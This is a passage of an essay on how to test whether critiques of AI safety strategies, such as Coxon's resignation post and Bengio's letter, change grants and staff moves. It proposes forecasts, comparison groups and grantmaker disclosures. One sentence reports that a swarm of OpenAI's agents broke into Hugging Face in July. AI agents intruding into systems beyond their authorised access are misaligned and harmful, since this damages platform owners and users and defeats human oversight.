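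Researchers hold several roles as well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero was among the first grantees of the Alignment Project, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Bengio on the project's advisory board. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's larger grantees, is also on the board. These overlaps make it hard to find a funder whose opinions formed independently of the critics, though they don't imply that anyone acted improperly.

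Decisions are also getting faster. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million for it. A persuasive essay could therefore redirect millions of dollars within two weeks, as one might have done by persuading a single officer at ARPA, and fewer people would have written down their reasons.

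A company's safety team can move its staff and computing time to another method months before any outside funder changes a grant. By the time the shift appears in a grant database, the team may have published a critique explaining its move, and the critique will seem to have come before the shift.

### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He argued that trying to "speedrun alignment" required extraordinary confidence that there was no better course. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. On 8 October, in an open letter in the online publication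 Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

Both texts come closest to criticising the plan to make AI safe from inside the companies racing to build it, whereas critiques of interpretability target a single method. If the two texts persuaded people, we would expect staff and money to move from company safety teams to independent organisations.

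Anthropic then listed its shares in November. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, the interviewer told Bengio that the listing had made many employees millionaires and some billionaires. If donations to independent safety groups double in 2027, the critiques may have persuaded the donors, or the donors may just have more to give. The listing could itself produce the shift the critics wanted, because an employee with valuable shares can afford to give up a salary and start a nonprofit.

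Some of the growth came too early for either text to have caused it. Coefficient made its $352 million of commitments in August. Its reasons included faster progress in AI and a wish to have organisations ready for a possible wave of new donations. The listing may therefore have raised safety funding before it happened. Such expectations were common by then. In July, Leicht had predicted in *The Flood* that many people who cared about AI safety would be very rich within months.

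Exact dates can mislead, because funding that follows a critique may have been planned before it. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Coefficient Giving edited its web page for *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new safety organisations. The programme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Coefficient is unlikely to have designed a programme of that size in a day.

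A week later Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million to LawZero. The award came three weeks before Bengio's letter, so the letter can't have caused it, though he had been making similar arguments for years. It came eight days after Coxon's post, very little time for two governments to agree on such a sum. The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* points to another possible influence. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the news caused widespread alarm.

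Staff had also begun to move. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Three days after Coxon's resignation, he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), in which he explained that the resignation had made him want to say more right away. Coxon's post therefore hastened Benton's essay but had no part in his departure, so dating departures by the essays that announce them would give the wrong date in this case.

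Coxon also wrote that he heard executives and senior researchers express the same fears in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Many of Anthropic's new millionaires had probably heard the argument long before September, so reading it in a post is less likely to have changed where they give.

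A comparison with Google DeepMind can partly separate the effect of the critiques from that of the listing. DeepMind's parent company has been publicly traded for years, so its employees received no windfall in November, but they could read the same appeals. The listing is a poor explanation if DeepMind's safety researchers also start leaving for independent organisations in unusual numbers, and a better one if only Anthropic's do. The comparison is imperfect because Coxon named Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google, and the Hugging Face breach could have alarmed employees everywhere.

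### A test planned in advance

The best time to plan a test is before the critique comes out. Suppose a critic is about to attack the approach in the invented example. Someone who expects the critique to matter should write down which funders will respond, by how much and by when. They might write, "The approach will fall to 20% of new grants from these five funders by the end of next year." Someone who expects it to matter little should do the same, perhaps predicting 27%. Both should give their forecasts to a third person, so that neither can later choose the deadline or measure that suits them.

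They also need to compare the approach with others that the critique doesn't mention but that depend on the same funders and face similar staff shortages. In the example, suppose three such approaches together grew from $40 million to $100 million, a factor of 2.5, because much of the new money went to new subjects. At that rate the criticised approach would have grown from $30 million to $75 million. It received $60 million, so the critique, or something else peculiar to the approach, can account for only $15 million of the $30 million gap. The other $15 million is due to older approaches losing share in general.

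Bad experimental results could still affect only the criticised approach, so the people running the test should list the important results due that year and agree beforehand on how each would probably affect funding.

The data must come from several sources. Grant databases show most of the public grants, and recipients' announcements can fill some gaps. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several funders behind one safety organisation's commitments, so an analyst must check that the same money isn't already in the databases. Job posts and fellowship places can show a change among newcomers before grants do. Credits and computing time need a separate count. Two people should sort all of these by research approach without seeing the dates, since anyone who knows when the critique appeared may be tempted to relabel doubtful cases.

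A single large grant can change an approach's share of funding by many percentage points, although it reflects one decision about one team. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is equal to nearly half of what Coefficient committed to the whole field in 2025. It is therefore sensible to count grants as well as dollars, and to repeat the calculation without the largest grant. Multi-year grants should be spread over the years they cover. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, runs for three years, or about $23 million a year.

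Calls for proposals show what funders wanted at a given date, which gives later calls a point of comparison. In one call, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research, starred its favourites, including work on jailbreaks, and marked with a dagger those where it would set a high bar. If a later call replaced an area's star with a dagger soon after a critique, researchers would at least know which decision to ask about.

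The most valuable step is to ask grantmakers, before they read the critique and again afterward, how much they expect to give the approach over the next year and how sure they are. There are so few grantmakers that a researcher could ask all of them. If one planned to give $5 million before reading the critique and $3 million afterward, that change would be better evidence of the critique's effect than any later interview. If the grantmaker had already cut the plan to $3 million before reading, the critique came too late to cause the cut.

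An experiment could also test the critique's effect. Suppose 40 grantmakers each rate the same ten proposals, giving each a score out of ten, and a random half read a draft of the critique first. If average scores typically vary by about 2 points from person to person, a difference of less than about 1.2 points between the groups could easily be chance, so the experiment would detect only a strong effect. The grantmakers would also have to avoid discussing the draft with one another, which would be hard in such a small community.

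Everyone should agree beforehand on what would count against the critique's influence:

| Evidence | Favours influence | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans written before reading | Grants end up well below the plan | Grants match the plan |
| Comparison approaches | They keep their shares | They lose just as much |
| Staff and computing time | They move after the draft circulates | They had already moved |
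| The critic's advice on where to spend | Money goes to an unusual choice the critic recommended | Money goes where the funder was already expanding |

No single row is decisive. For example, a funder could stick to its plan while a critique discourages applicants, and funding would still fall the following year.

### What grantmakers could publish

Funders could make a critique's effect much easier to judge by recording, for every large grant, the amount the grantmaker first had in mind and the amount finally approved. They could add a sentence on what changed the amount and, if it was an argument, when the grantmaker first came across it. This would take a few minutes, which matters where staff time is scarce. Funders could publish these notes a year or two later, when applicants and rival funders have less to gain from them.

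Figures for rejected applications would also help, because a list of funded projects doesn't show whether an approach won fewer grants because fewer researchers applied or because reviewers became harder to convince. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, about 7.5% of applications. Suppose an approach had 15 successes from 200 applications in one round and 8 successes in the next. If applications had fallen to 100, the success rate would hardly have changed, so the loss would have begun with researchers who no longer applied. If there were still 200 applications, the reviewers would have become harder to convince.

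For grants that must stay private, a funder could release a yearly total for each approach without naming recipients. It could also state which of its advisers had published opinions on the approaches they judged. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes some existing infrastructure for this: grantmaking.ai, a public repository of funding opportunities where people can share evaluations.

Publishing grantmakers' notes could let applicants copy the phrases that had raised other people's grants, as military researchers learned to do under the Mansfield Amendment. Grantmakers who expect outsiders to read their notes may also write down respectable reasons and leave out the real ones, such as doubts about a team's leader. An independent researcher with confidential access to the original notes could instead check a sample and publish only how often the stated reasons matched those in the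 notes.
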